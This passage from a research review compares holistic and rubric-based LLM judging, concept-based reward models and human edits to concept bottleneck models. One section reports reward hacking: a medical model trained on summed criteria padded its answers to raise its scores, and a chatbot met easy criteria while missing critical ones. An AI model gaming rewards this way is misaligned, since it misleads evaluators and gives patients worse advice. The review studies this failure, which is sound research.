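The 0.536 and 0.167 figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly to judge how well separate criteria work. The first is how well GPT-4o reproduced people's overall scores, and the second is how well it reproduced their answers to the questions, which is closer to concept accuracy than to task fidelity. The 0.167 also comes from asking all the questions in one request, which led both judges to answer yes far too often. With one request per question, GPT-4o's figure rose to 0.464.

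Even 0.464 and 0.536 are hard to compare, because yes-or-no answers produce many ties. If people answer yes to half of the questions, a judge that gives every "yes" case a higher probability than every "no" case reaches a tau of only 0.71. If people answer yes to 80 percent, the maximum is 0.57. These limits assume that the figures compare individual answers, as Huynh and colleagues' description suggests. People's overall scores are averages of three ratings on a five-point scale, so they have fewer ties and the maximum tau is higher.

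The last row of the table best measures how much a strict bottleneck would reduce agreement with people here, since it compares their overall verdicts with a score computed only from the judge's separate answers. Scoring by separate criteria lowered agreement from 0.536 to 0.474 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.421 for Llama. The gap grew when the judges also had three graded examples, which raised agreement for overall scores to 0.585 and 0.578. Agreement for scores computed from separate answers barely changed, at 0.459 and 0.424.

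Part of this loss comes from the rule for combining the answers. The same experts gave overall scores and answered the yes-or-no questions, and both covered the same requirements, but the overall scores had a tau of only 0.534 with the share of questions answered yes. So even a judge that answered every question exactly as the experts did would agree with their overall scores no better than GPT-4o did by giving an overall score directly.

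An instruction might ask for a four-line poem in Spanish about the sea that doesn't use the word "blue". A rubric might check separately whether the response is a poem, has four lines, is in Spanish, is about the sea and avoids the word. With equal weights, a poem that fails only because it is in English and one that fails only because it has five lines both score 80 percent, though most people would probably rate the English poem much lower. Huynh and colleagues suggest equal weighting as a reason why separate criteria did worse. It cannot explain the fall from 0.464 to 0.167, where only the way of asking changed, but it could explain much of the remaining gap.

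In the earlier forum example, training on moderators' verdicts would correct such weights. That is harder here because each instruction has its own questions, so there is no common set of weights to learn. A person or a model has to judge how much each requirement matters.

The essay results were mixed. Huynh and colleagues used three essay questions from ASAP, with overall scores from one group of raters and trait scores from another. They combined the traits by Pareto dominance, under which essay A is better than essay B only if A scores at least as high on every trait and higher on at least one. If A scores 5, 5, 5 and 3 and B scores 2, 2, 2 and 4, neither essay counts as better.

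| Essay question | GPT-4o, overall score | GPT-4o, combined traits | Llama, overall score | Llama, combined traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | 0.437 | 0.279 | 0.576 | 0.467 |
| Response to a story | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| Response to an excerpt | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.666 | 0.637 |

All of these figures measure agreement with people's overall scores. Combined traits did worse in five of six comparisons, but the loss was large only for the persuasive essays. Adding examples and background to the trait prompts raised GPT-4o's three figures to 0.401, 0.682 and 0.644. Huynh and colleagues chose Pareto dominance as a cautious rule that assumes nothing about how traits trade off, and they describe the results as a lower bound. The two groups of raters also used different criteria. For the persuasive essays, the instructions for overall scores were to ignore spelling and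 grammar, but "conventions" was one of the traits.

Other essay studies are inconclusive. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), agreement was highest on a collection with one overall score, while the best model reached only 0.321 on a collection with six traits. But the two collections had different essays and raters, so the gap may have little to do with the form of the rubric. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that replacing one human rater with a model did not lower agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. The total score was the sum of the criteria scores for both people and models, so the study cannot show what an overall judgment would have added.

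### What the checks ask for

A judge can answer every question correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the rubric contains the wrong questions. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports on the security of 12 invented cloud systems. They planted the flaws in the systems and in the reports, so they knew that 24 reports were correct and 48 were not. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every question.

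About 96 percent of the correct reports passed when the researchers wrote six checks per system, but about 4 percent passed when a language model wrote 12. Every flawed report failed under both lists. Most of the harmful checks required something that the task never had, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Across three Claude models used as judges, between 96 and 100 percent of correct reports passed the researchers' checks, and between 0 and 4 percent passed the generated ones.

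Judges giving overall verdicts without a list of checks were instead too lenient. All three passed every correct report, but each also passed 75 to 100 percent of the reports that had missed a real problem. Overall scores varied more between judges, too. When a report needed 5 out of 5 on a general scale to pass, one judge passed 12.5 percent of the correct reports and another 79.2 percent. A good list was clearly better than an overall impression for finding omissions in a report with known contents.

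The results changed when Asgari and colleagues used human labels. In one dataset, people had marked whether answers and summaries contained anything their source did not support. The table shows how well a judge did using general checks that a language model had written.

| How the judge decided | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no checks | 80.6% | 88.1% |
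| 3 checks, all must pass | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks, all must pass | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks, all must pass | 41.2% | 95.0% |

One check ruled out conclusions not directly stated in the source. More than half of the faithful answers to questions failed it, because answering from several passages usually takes some inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

When the judge read the same ten requirements as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0 percent of the faithful responses. Most of the extra strictness therefore came from the rule that a single "no" fails a response. Small errors compound under this rule, as they did under the pet code. In the security task, allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed a generated checklist from 5.6 to 69.4 percent, with the judge's answers unchanged.

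*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's answers fixed, changed how the answers were weighted and grouped, and found no consistent improvement. This is compatible with the earlier result, because different weighted averages of the same answers often put responses in a similar order. Replacing the average with a rule that one failure decides the score is a much larger change. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a rule between the two, taking a weighted average but setting the score to zero if the response fails any essential criterion. Under this rule, the answer about chest pain that never mentions an ambulance would score 0 instead of 0.5.

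Weights can also mislead readers. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects. If a judge scores one criterion 0.9 when a response meets it and 0.1 when it doesn't, but scores another 0.6 and 0.4, meeting the first adds four times as much to the total as meeting the second. Rounding each score to yes or no removes the imbalance but leaves many responses tied.

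### Clearer wording and better criteria

If judges disagree about a criterion, a natural remedy is to clarify its wording. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies. They split each rubric into clauses and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. A language model then rewrote these clauses without seeing any human ratings.

On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (difference in Kendall's tau −0.007, 95 percent confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting randomly chosen clauses produced little of the gain among judges, so targeting the disputed clauses mattered. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement rose convincingly.

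A likely reason is that clarification replaces several possible readings of a clause with one. If a rewritten clause says that a coherent summary mentions events in order, all five judges can apply it the same way. But the experts never saw that clause and may have meant something else by "coherent".

Automated judges also share errors that splitting the rubric does not remove. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared such judges on seven sets of texts that people had rated on graded scales. In every set, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On essays by English learners, for example, average agreement was 0.38 among judges and 0.18 between judges and people. The pattern held whether language-model judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests that it depends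 on the criterion. For a fairly objective measure of task quality, agreement between judges and people reached 88 percent of the agreement among people. On more subjective rubrics, the judges resembled one another more than they resembled people.

Some evidence also favours splitting judgments up. Malaquias Jr. (2026) argues in *Prosa* that an overall score makes a judge weigh many qualities at once, which takes a strong model and hides the reasons for the score, and that a question about one criterion is easier to answer. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) cite theoretical and experimental work in which checklists outperformed reward models that give a single score.

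Recursive Rubric Decomposition, from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), starts with a rubric written by a language model. It splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes those that overlap or conflict, and flags those that seem to reward the worse response. According to Malaquias Jr., the refined rubrics made judges more accurate and reward models more stable on several open-ended tasks. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* also warns against splitting too far, because very narrow criteria may describe quirks of the sample responses rather than anything people care about.

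This is compatible with the bad results from generated checklists, because the method removes criteria as well as adding them. Asgari and colleagues asked a language model to improve their good checklist without any outside evidence. It added so many requirements that the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97 to 6 percent. Showing a model 36 reports with correct verdicts improved a bad checklist, raising the share from 6 to more than 80 percent. Criteria seem to improve when they are corrected using overall verdicts, much as Agrawal and colleagues used people's decisions to find the features that their readable model lacked.

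Many datasets record which of two responses a person preferred, but *CriterAlign* (2026) notes that most rubric methods score each response alone, so they may mark both as meeting a criterion even when one meets it much better. Its method has the judge compare the two responses on each criterion.

### Criteria as a training reward

The comparisons so far scored fixed texts in different ways. When developers train a chatbot to score well, its answers change too, and any gap between meeting the criteria and answering well can grow. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares explicit and implicit aggregation as rewards for a medical language model. The table shows the model's scores on two medical tests after 200 training steps, before and after adjusting for answer length.

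| Test | Explicit aggregation | Implicit aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

The model trained on separate criteria met 89.6 percent of them, compared with 72.9 percent for the model trained on one overall score, but its answers grew to about twice the length. When the scores are added up (explicit aggregation), meeting another criterion always increases the reward. The KMed developers suggest that a judge giving one overall score (implicit aggregation) may stop raising it once the answer is good enough. They chose implicit aggregation. The judge had the full rubric in both cases, so the result counts against adding up separate scores, not against having criteria.

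The unadjusted tests could not reveal the problem because HealthBench also scores answers against lists of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a related failure, in which a chatbot makes up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. In the chest-pain example, training could reward the model for a calm and thorough answer that doesn't mention an ambulance.

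### Reward models built from concepts

Calling a judge for every answer is expensive, so developers often train a reward model instead, which gives each response a score. Its training examples are pairs of responses, each labeled with the one people preferred. The formula from the forum example turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the first one wins.

An ordinary reward model computes the score directly from the text. The model in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) computes it from ten concepts, including correctness, safety, honesty and verbosity. A separate network sets the weight of each concept based on the user's request.

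Suppose response A scores 0.2 higher than B on correctness and 1 higher on verbosity. For a request to summarise something in one sentence, the weights might be 3 for correctness and −2 for verbosity. A's score relative to B's is then 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, and its chance of being preferred is 0.20. For a request to explain something in detail, the verbosity weight might be 1 instead, which raises A's relative score to 1.6 and its chance of being preferred to 0.83. The same concept can therefore count against a response for one request and in its favour for another. The network that sets the weights does not take the response as input, so the response can affect the score only through its concept values.

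The experiment does not show how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues then computed the "preferred" response from a weighted sum of those same labels. The ten concepts therefore contained everything needed to determine the preference, and the experiment included no unrestricted reward model for comparison. Laguna and colleagues aimed to find out which concept labels are most worth requesting. Requesting the most informative labels improved concept accuracy faster than requesting random ones, but the model's predictions of the preferred response hardly changed.

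An earlier system, ArmoRM (2024), also predicted scores for several named qualities and used a second network to weight them. Laguna and colleagues object that some of its concepts repeated one another, that its labels came from different datasets, and that nobody had tested how accurate its concepts were. Its language model had also already been trained on the same preference data, so the concept scores could have contained information about the preferences.

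Other researchers learn the concepts from data. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal signals as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any text. A final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of these features. Zhang and colleagues report that language models trained with this reward did better than those trained with conventional reward models. Such a bottleneck therefore need not reduce performance, but no person chose its features. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, GPT-4o named them afterwards from texts that activated them. One feature that the preprint links to human preference covers privacy, respect and responsible communication, which is broad enough to contain several separate judgments.

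The names may also be only loosely related to the task. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most important features for predicting which statements are truthful, and only four directly concern whether a statement is correct. Others include features for summarising statements and for joking, which may correlate with truth or falsehood in that dataset without being reasons to call a statement true.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison with an unrestricted model. They studied seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each pair of responses, they subtracted one response's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, from the other's. A sparse autoencoder turned the difference into 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. A language model then described each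 feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that learned from the full text. Since guessing gives 0.5, the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance. They captured 84 percent of the advantage of a predictor that used the embeddings directly, which implies an AUC of about 0.70 for that predictor. About a third of the gap with the reward model therefore seems to come from replacing embeddings with a few features. The rest is the difference between using fixed embeddings and training a model on the task.

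*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports an even shorter list. In six datasets, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict. Embeddings miss part of what a full reward model can learn, so this result is weaker than it may sound. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) similarly finds that a small set of preferences covers much of the variation between people, though that variation doesn't include everything that makes one response better than another.

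The features in Movva and colleagues' study also contain more information than their names. The regression used each feature's numerical value, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures everything that activates a feature. They checked the descriptions against explanations that annotators had written for their own choices. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

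Even an incomplete list of this kind can expose a problem in the data. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and users often voted for toxic content. Movva and colleagues changed the labels on the harmful examples and trained a new reward model, which scored 37 percent higher on a safety test without losing overall performance.

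## Whether people catch more errors when they can see and edit concepts

A moderator can correct a concept only after noticing that its value is wrong. Most experiments on interventions skip this step by having a program insert the annotated values, as Koh and colleagues did.

### Why simulated corrections look better than real ones

The program always has the annotated answer. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) had people supply the answers instead. They showed 125 crowdworkers photographs of scenes and asked which concepts on a list were present. A weighted sum of the answers then gave a score to each of four scene types, including the one an image model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct answers gave the model's prediction the highest score, so a participant who made no mistakes would have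 recovered that prediction every time.

| Concepts on the list | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's prediction recovered from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

Participants with longer lists spent less time on each concept and missed more of them. Another group saw only example photographs of each scene type, with no concepts, and correctly guessed the model's prediction 60.0 percent of the time, taking a median of 11.6 seconds. Results varied so much between participants that a gap of a few points means little. Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people to choose between short lists and longer ones that explained more predictions correctly. Eighty-two percent chose lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose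 64, which is still fewer than the 112 concepts in the standard bird model.

The species-level annotations of the bird data also make simulated corrections look more effective than they are. If a bird faces away from the camera, as in an example from Bogani and colleagues, a program can still insert "striped breast", but a reviewer cannot check it. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, found that corrections worked markedly better with answers pooled over a whole species than with individual annotators' answers for each photograph.

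### Which concept to ask about

If a reviewer has time to check only a few concepts, it matters which ones. Koh and colleagues used the same order for every input. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead compute a score for each concept on each input:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept. Influence is how much the probability of the current decision would change, on average, if the person supplied the concept's value. Cost accounts for the expertise a question requires. Anyone can spot a fracture on some chest x-rays, for example, but other findings need a radiologist. The system asks about the concept with the highest score, inserts the answer, recomputes the decision and repeats until its budget runs out.

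Take the earlier comment to which the soft forum model gave a removal probability of 0.60.

| Concept | Predicted probability | Uncertainty (bits) | Removal probability if present | Removal probability if absent | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Attacks a person | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.053 |
| Threat | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.051 |

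If the costs are equal, the system's first question is about "attacks a person". The influence figures are small because the method averages over the possible answers before it measures the change. For "attacks a person", the average is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.55, which is close to the current probability of 0.60, although either answer would move that probability by about 0.3.

With five questions per image, Chauhan and colleagues' models were 5 to 10 percent more accurate than competing methods on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays. The answers again came from the annotations.

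Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tried this on text in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They approximated the second stage with a few small decision trees and ranked combinations of up to three concepts by how strongly they separated the possible labels. Three doctoral students annotated a small set of news articles and restaurant reviews that the model had misclassified. One review praised everything except the loud music, and the model predicted five stars instead of four because it had wrongly detected a statement about the customer's expectations. The tree method ranked that concept among the first to check, and correcting it fixed the rating.

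A simpler ranking, based on each concept's weight times its predicted value, did worse than a random order. One weakness of this ranking is that when the forum model misses a threat, the threat concept's value is near 0, so its product is also near 0 and it goes to the bottom of the list. The test was also easy for any method because it included only wrong predictions. A working moderator doesn't know which predictions are wrong and may introduce errors into correct ones.

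Every question also takes up the reviewer's time. In their Sudoku task, Skirzyński and colleagues measured the work saved as the share of grids the model decided minus the share of concepts people had to check. With up to three checks per uncertain grid, the ordinary bottleneck saved 81.9 percent of the work. Checking all 27 concepts let it decide more grids but reduced the saving to 74.5 percent, though that figure varied a lot between runs.

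### When the reviewer is unsure or wrong

Some methods ask people about the concepts for which the detector's predictions are most uncertain, but Collins and colleagues warn that people may find the same concepts hard. Suppose a detector is right about each of the three forum concepts 95 percent of the time and a tired moderator 80 percent of the time. If errors on the three concepts are independent, the detector gets all three right for 86 percent of comments, while a moderator who replaced every value would do so for only 51 percent.

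The benefit of corrections also depends on which concepts the reviewer gets wrong. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model that corrected concepts by looking at the picture. Both were right about 80 percent of the time, but the expert's corrections produced 42 percent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's produced only 11 percent. The expert made mistakes equally often on all concepts, while the language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the expert's and the language model's gains were swapped as well.

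A model can learn when to rely on a fallible person. In Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, each concept detector has an extra option, which is to hand the question over. A wrong answer costs 1 whoever gives it, and handing over costs an additional λ. It is therefore best to hand over when

λ + person's chance of error < model's chance of error

With λ at 0.05 and a moderator who is wrong 20 percent of the time, the left side is 0.25. If a detector gives "attacks a person" a probability of 0.4, the answer "absent" has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, so the question should go to the moderator. If the chance of error is only 10 percent, the detector's answer should be used. Pugnana and colleagues ran tests with simulated people who were right 100, 80 or 60 percent of the time. Training requires examples of the person's own answers, and a forum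 with many moderators might not have these for each one.

People can also be unsure, but a standard intervention forces them to mark each concept as present or absent. Collins and colleagues let 89 crowdworkers express doubt by dragging bars to show how likely each option was. Each person rated 28 features, such as wing colour, for each of two birds. Participants tended to understate small probabilities and overstate large ones, often rounding them to 0 or 100 percent.

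When the researchers used these answers as corrections, the models improved much less than they did with certain, correct answers, and some answers turned a right prediction into a wrong one. This happened even when the researchers chose the questions knowing which answers would help most. Training on uncertain concept labels recovered part of the loss. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong, so the results may be worse than they would be on ordinary photographs.

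### Dermatologists and card players

In all of these experiments, people at most supplied concept values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people use a concept bottleneck model to make their own decisions. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology looked at ten photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model displayed a suggested label and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for each concept. The suggested label was correct for seven of the ten photographs.

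Seven of the doctors used the sliders, making 93 edits. Their edits mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Only 14 of the edits changed the suggested label. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors and the model rely on different concepts. A doctor can correct "scale" without changing the diagnosis if the model gives that concept little weight.

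Doctors who edited were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who did not. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Furby and colleagues also suggest that editing protects people from trusting the model too much. When doctors made no edits, they chose the model's first suggestion 81.8 percent of the time, although it was right only 70 percent of the time. When they edited, they chose it 65.6 percent of the time. But doctors may have edited because they already disagreed with the model. After their edits, they agreed with its final suggestion exactly as often as with its first.

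In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Showing the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 percent with an accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent with a less accurate one. Letting players also edit the concepts brought no further significant gain. Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups of 13 and the use of sliders for concepts that are either true or false. They also note that the dermatology study had no group working without the model, so it cannot show whether the model helped.

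### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two studies of their own, with 705 participants. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they distinguished between the two sparrow species described earlier. Each person classified ten items, five from each class, and the model classified eight of the ten correctly. The researchers randomly assigned people to work without support, with the model's label only, with the label and six concepts, or with concepts that they could also edit. They didn't tell participants whether their answers were right.

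The email task was familiar but used fuzzy concepts such as "time pressure", "problem alert" and "operational tone". The sparrow task was unfamiliar, but the researchers made its concepts easy to see by using only photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird. They also checked the annotations by hand.

The table shows the percentage of items that participants classified correctly. Each person saw eight items that the model got right and two that it got wrong, so the figures marked "about" can be calculated from the published averages.

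| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right | Sparrows the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |
| Editable concepts, only people who edited | No significant change | 86 | 91 | 65 |

All three kinds of support helped people classify emails, with no significant overall difference between them. When the model was wrong, people who could see the concepts classified 68 percent of the emails correctly, against 55 percent for people who saw only the label. The unaided group did about as well on these emails as the group that saw the concepts, so seeing the concepts seems to have kept people from following a wrong label, but not to have helped them spot fraud they would otherwise have missed. People who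 could edit the concepts did not do significantly better on these emails than people who saw only the label.

On sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. The label-only group did not, but it also did not differ significantly from the groups with concepts. The improvement came from birds that the model had identified correctly. On birds it had misidentified, people with any kind of support did worse than people with none, although these differences were not statistically significant. Seeing the concepts made people more accurate but did not help them catch the model's errors.

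The concepts may also have helped by teaching people about sparrows. The instructions told participants in the two concept groups which features indicate which species, while the other groups got only three example photographs of each species. A fifth group with the same list of features but no model would show how much of the gain came from the list alone.

### What editing added

People made far fewer edits than are assumed in simulation. They changed 33 percent of the wrong concept values for sparrows and 22 percent for emails, along with 5 and 9 percent of the correct ones. In each study, about a third of the people who could edit never did. Those who did edit sparrow concepts corrected only about half of the errors.

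The sparrow model identified 81.4 percent of the 59 birds in its test set using its own concept predictions, and would have identified all of them if every concept had been set to its annotated value. The people who could make those corrections reached 83 percent.

Even perfect corrections to the concepts would hardly have improved the email model, which classified about 92.3 percent of its test set correctly with its own concept values and about 93 percent with the annotated ones. This complicates Bogani and colleagues' explanation that editing brought no gain because the concepts were fuzzy and people were confident in their own judgment. The two studies also differed in how familiar the task was, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of fuzziness.

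The best result for editing is the 86 percent among people who edited sparrow concepts, significantly above the 79 percent for label only (p = 0.049). However, this comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups, because it leaves out people who ignored the editing tool. Those people may have been less motivated, and similar people remain in the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because leaving out the same kind of people made no comparable difference on emails. This is only partly convincing, since motivation may matter more when people have to study an unfamiliar bird.

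A fairer estimate compares everyone who could edit the concepts with everyone who could only see them. The figures are 83 percent for the first group and 82 percent for the second. If the option to edit had no effect on people who never used it, the gain among those who did was about 1.5 percentage points.

Overall trust scores did not differ between the supported groups, but people who edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for emails was 3.5 among people who edited and 4 in the label-only group. For sparrows, the medians were 4 and 5. Some scepticism is useful, but the model was more accurate than unaided participants, with about 80 percent of items correct compared with about 73 to 76 percent. Seeing the model's mistakes about concepts may have led people to underrate its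 labels.

An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data suggests the same thing. When the model's label was right, people who could see but not edit the concepts seemed less likely to follow the label as the number of wrong concepts rose. People who could edit the concepts showed no such pattern. The difference between the groups was barely significant.

### Concepts that reviewers can dispute

Most concepts in moderation and marking are fuzzy. Two of the researchers independently annotated the concepts in both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, and they agreed on 90 percent of the bird values but only 74 percent of the email values. "Attacks a person" and "clear thesis" are probably more like the email concepts than the bird concepts. When a moderator changes such a value, the detector may have been wrong, or the moderator may understand the concept differently from the people who annotated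 the training data. In the second case, the corrected value means something different from what the model learned.

Bogani and colleagues expect concepts to help most when people are unsure of the verdict but can easily recognise the concepts. But experienced moderators and teachers may often know that a comment should be removed or that an essay deserves a low grade, while hesitating over which concepts apply.

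Every task in both studies had a ground truth. An email was either fraudulent or not, a sparrow belonged to one species, the skin photographs had diagnoses, and a strategy guide defined the right moves in Blackjack. Forum moderation has no ground truth, so researchers would have to compare a moderator's decision with those of other moderators, and a disagreement could be a mistake or a difference in values.

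Editing can also be misused in a way that these tasks could not reveal. A moderator who has already decided to remove a comment can switch on "attacks a person" to change the model's decision to removal. If the concept is vague, the edit is hard to dispute. The screen then shows a reason for the removal that the moderator chose to fit the verdict. A forum could test for this by asking some moderators to set the concept values before they see the model's decision, and others to edit them with the decision in view. If the second group's edits more often moved the model's decision towards the moderator's own verdict, those edits would be a poor record of what was in the comment.

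Editing seems more promising when people are the authority on the concepts, such as their own interests. A user who removes "sport" from a list of interests is unlikely to be mistaken, and nobody else has to agree. Furby and colleagues describe a system by Mysore and colleagues that recommends texts from a profile of concepts. When users edited their own profiles, the recommendations became 20 to 47 percent more accurate.

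## Whether agreement with holistic judgment is the right goal

Under task fidelity, every departure from the human verdict counts as the model's mistake. Suppose a moderator at the end of a long shift removes a comment they would have kept in the morning. A model that keeps the comment scores lower on task fidelity, although it may have made the better decision. A gap between a bottleneck model's verdicts and human verdicts is therefore a drawback only if the human verdicts are worth matching.

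Psychologists have argued about a similar question since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well.

### Formulas that out-predict experts

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with Pennsylvania's parole board. A board member can weigh each prisoner's file as a whole, while a formula adds up the same few facts in the same way for everyone. Years later, researchers can check whether the board member or the formula better predicted who would commit another crime.

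*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. Each study compared a formula with experts who combined the information in their heads. With one possible exception, the experts had all the information the formulas used, and they often had more. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with what happened later.

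| Outcome | Formula | Experts' overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Some of the formulas were plain averages. In one of the pooled studies, Dawes combined applicants' cognitive ability, past achievement and the quality of their undergraduate institution. The formula's scores correlated with later academic success at 0.40, while the admissions committee's ratings correlated with it at 0.19, although the latter figure came from only 23 students.

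The last row of the table has the weakest evidence, because the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. In one study of 38 of them, faculty ratings did better than the formula, at 0.74 against 0.54. Without that study, the experts' average would fall to about 0.38. Under the strictest correction for fitting formulas to small samples, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better than the formulas on any.

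### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, which splits an expert's judgment into a weighted sum of the facts and departures from that sum. The standard equation is

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcome. *R*ₑ is how well the best formula predicts the outcome, *R*ₛ is how closely the expert follows the formula that best fits their judgments, and *G* is how well the two formulas agree. *C* is the correlation between the expert's departures from their formula and the best formula's errors in predicting the outcome.

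With the job performance figures, if *C* is 0 and *G* and *R*ₛ are both 0.8, the expert's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.44 × 0.8, or about 0.28. A formula that copies the expert's usual weights has an *R*ₛ of 1, which raises accuracy to 0.8 × 0.44, or about 0.35. The formula does better because it applies the same weights every time, whereas the expert might stress past achievements for one candidate and the interview for another. According to Kuncel and colleagues, models of judges consistently outperform the judges themselves.

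An expert's departures from the formula could still be worthwhile if they reflected something important that the formula lacked. In this example, *C* would have to exceed about 0.13 for the expert to beat the copy. Kuncel and colleagues report that *C* is typically zero or very small.

For a bottleneck model, *C* measures whether a judge notices anything useful that the concept list leaves out. If *C* is zero, training a side channel on that judge's ratings adds nothing useful. The studies of hiring and admissions are therefore a reason not to assume that an overall impression contains valuable information just because nobody can put it into words.

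Kuncel and colleagues also suggest that approximate weights are often good enough, because a weighted sum stays accurate when its weights are somewhat wrong. The exception is when a weight changes sign, which they say nobody has observed in this literature. Particularists, however, expect the same reason to count for a judgment in one case and against it in another. Both may be right about their own examples. Good grades rarely count against an applicant, but a joke can make a comment milder in one thread and worse in another.

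None of this favours a bottleneck over an end-to-end model. Kuncel and colleagues call a method mechanical if it applies the same algorithm to every case, and a neural network can do that too. A network that learns from thousands of moderators' verdicts can also average out their inconsistencies. Many of the formulas used scores that people had assigned in interviews or assessment exercises, and Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. This supports applying a readable formula to concept scores assigned by people more directly than applying one to scores predicted by a network.

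### Scoring the parts first

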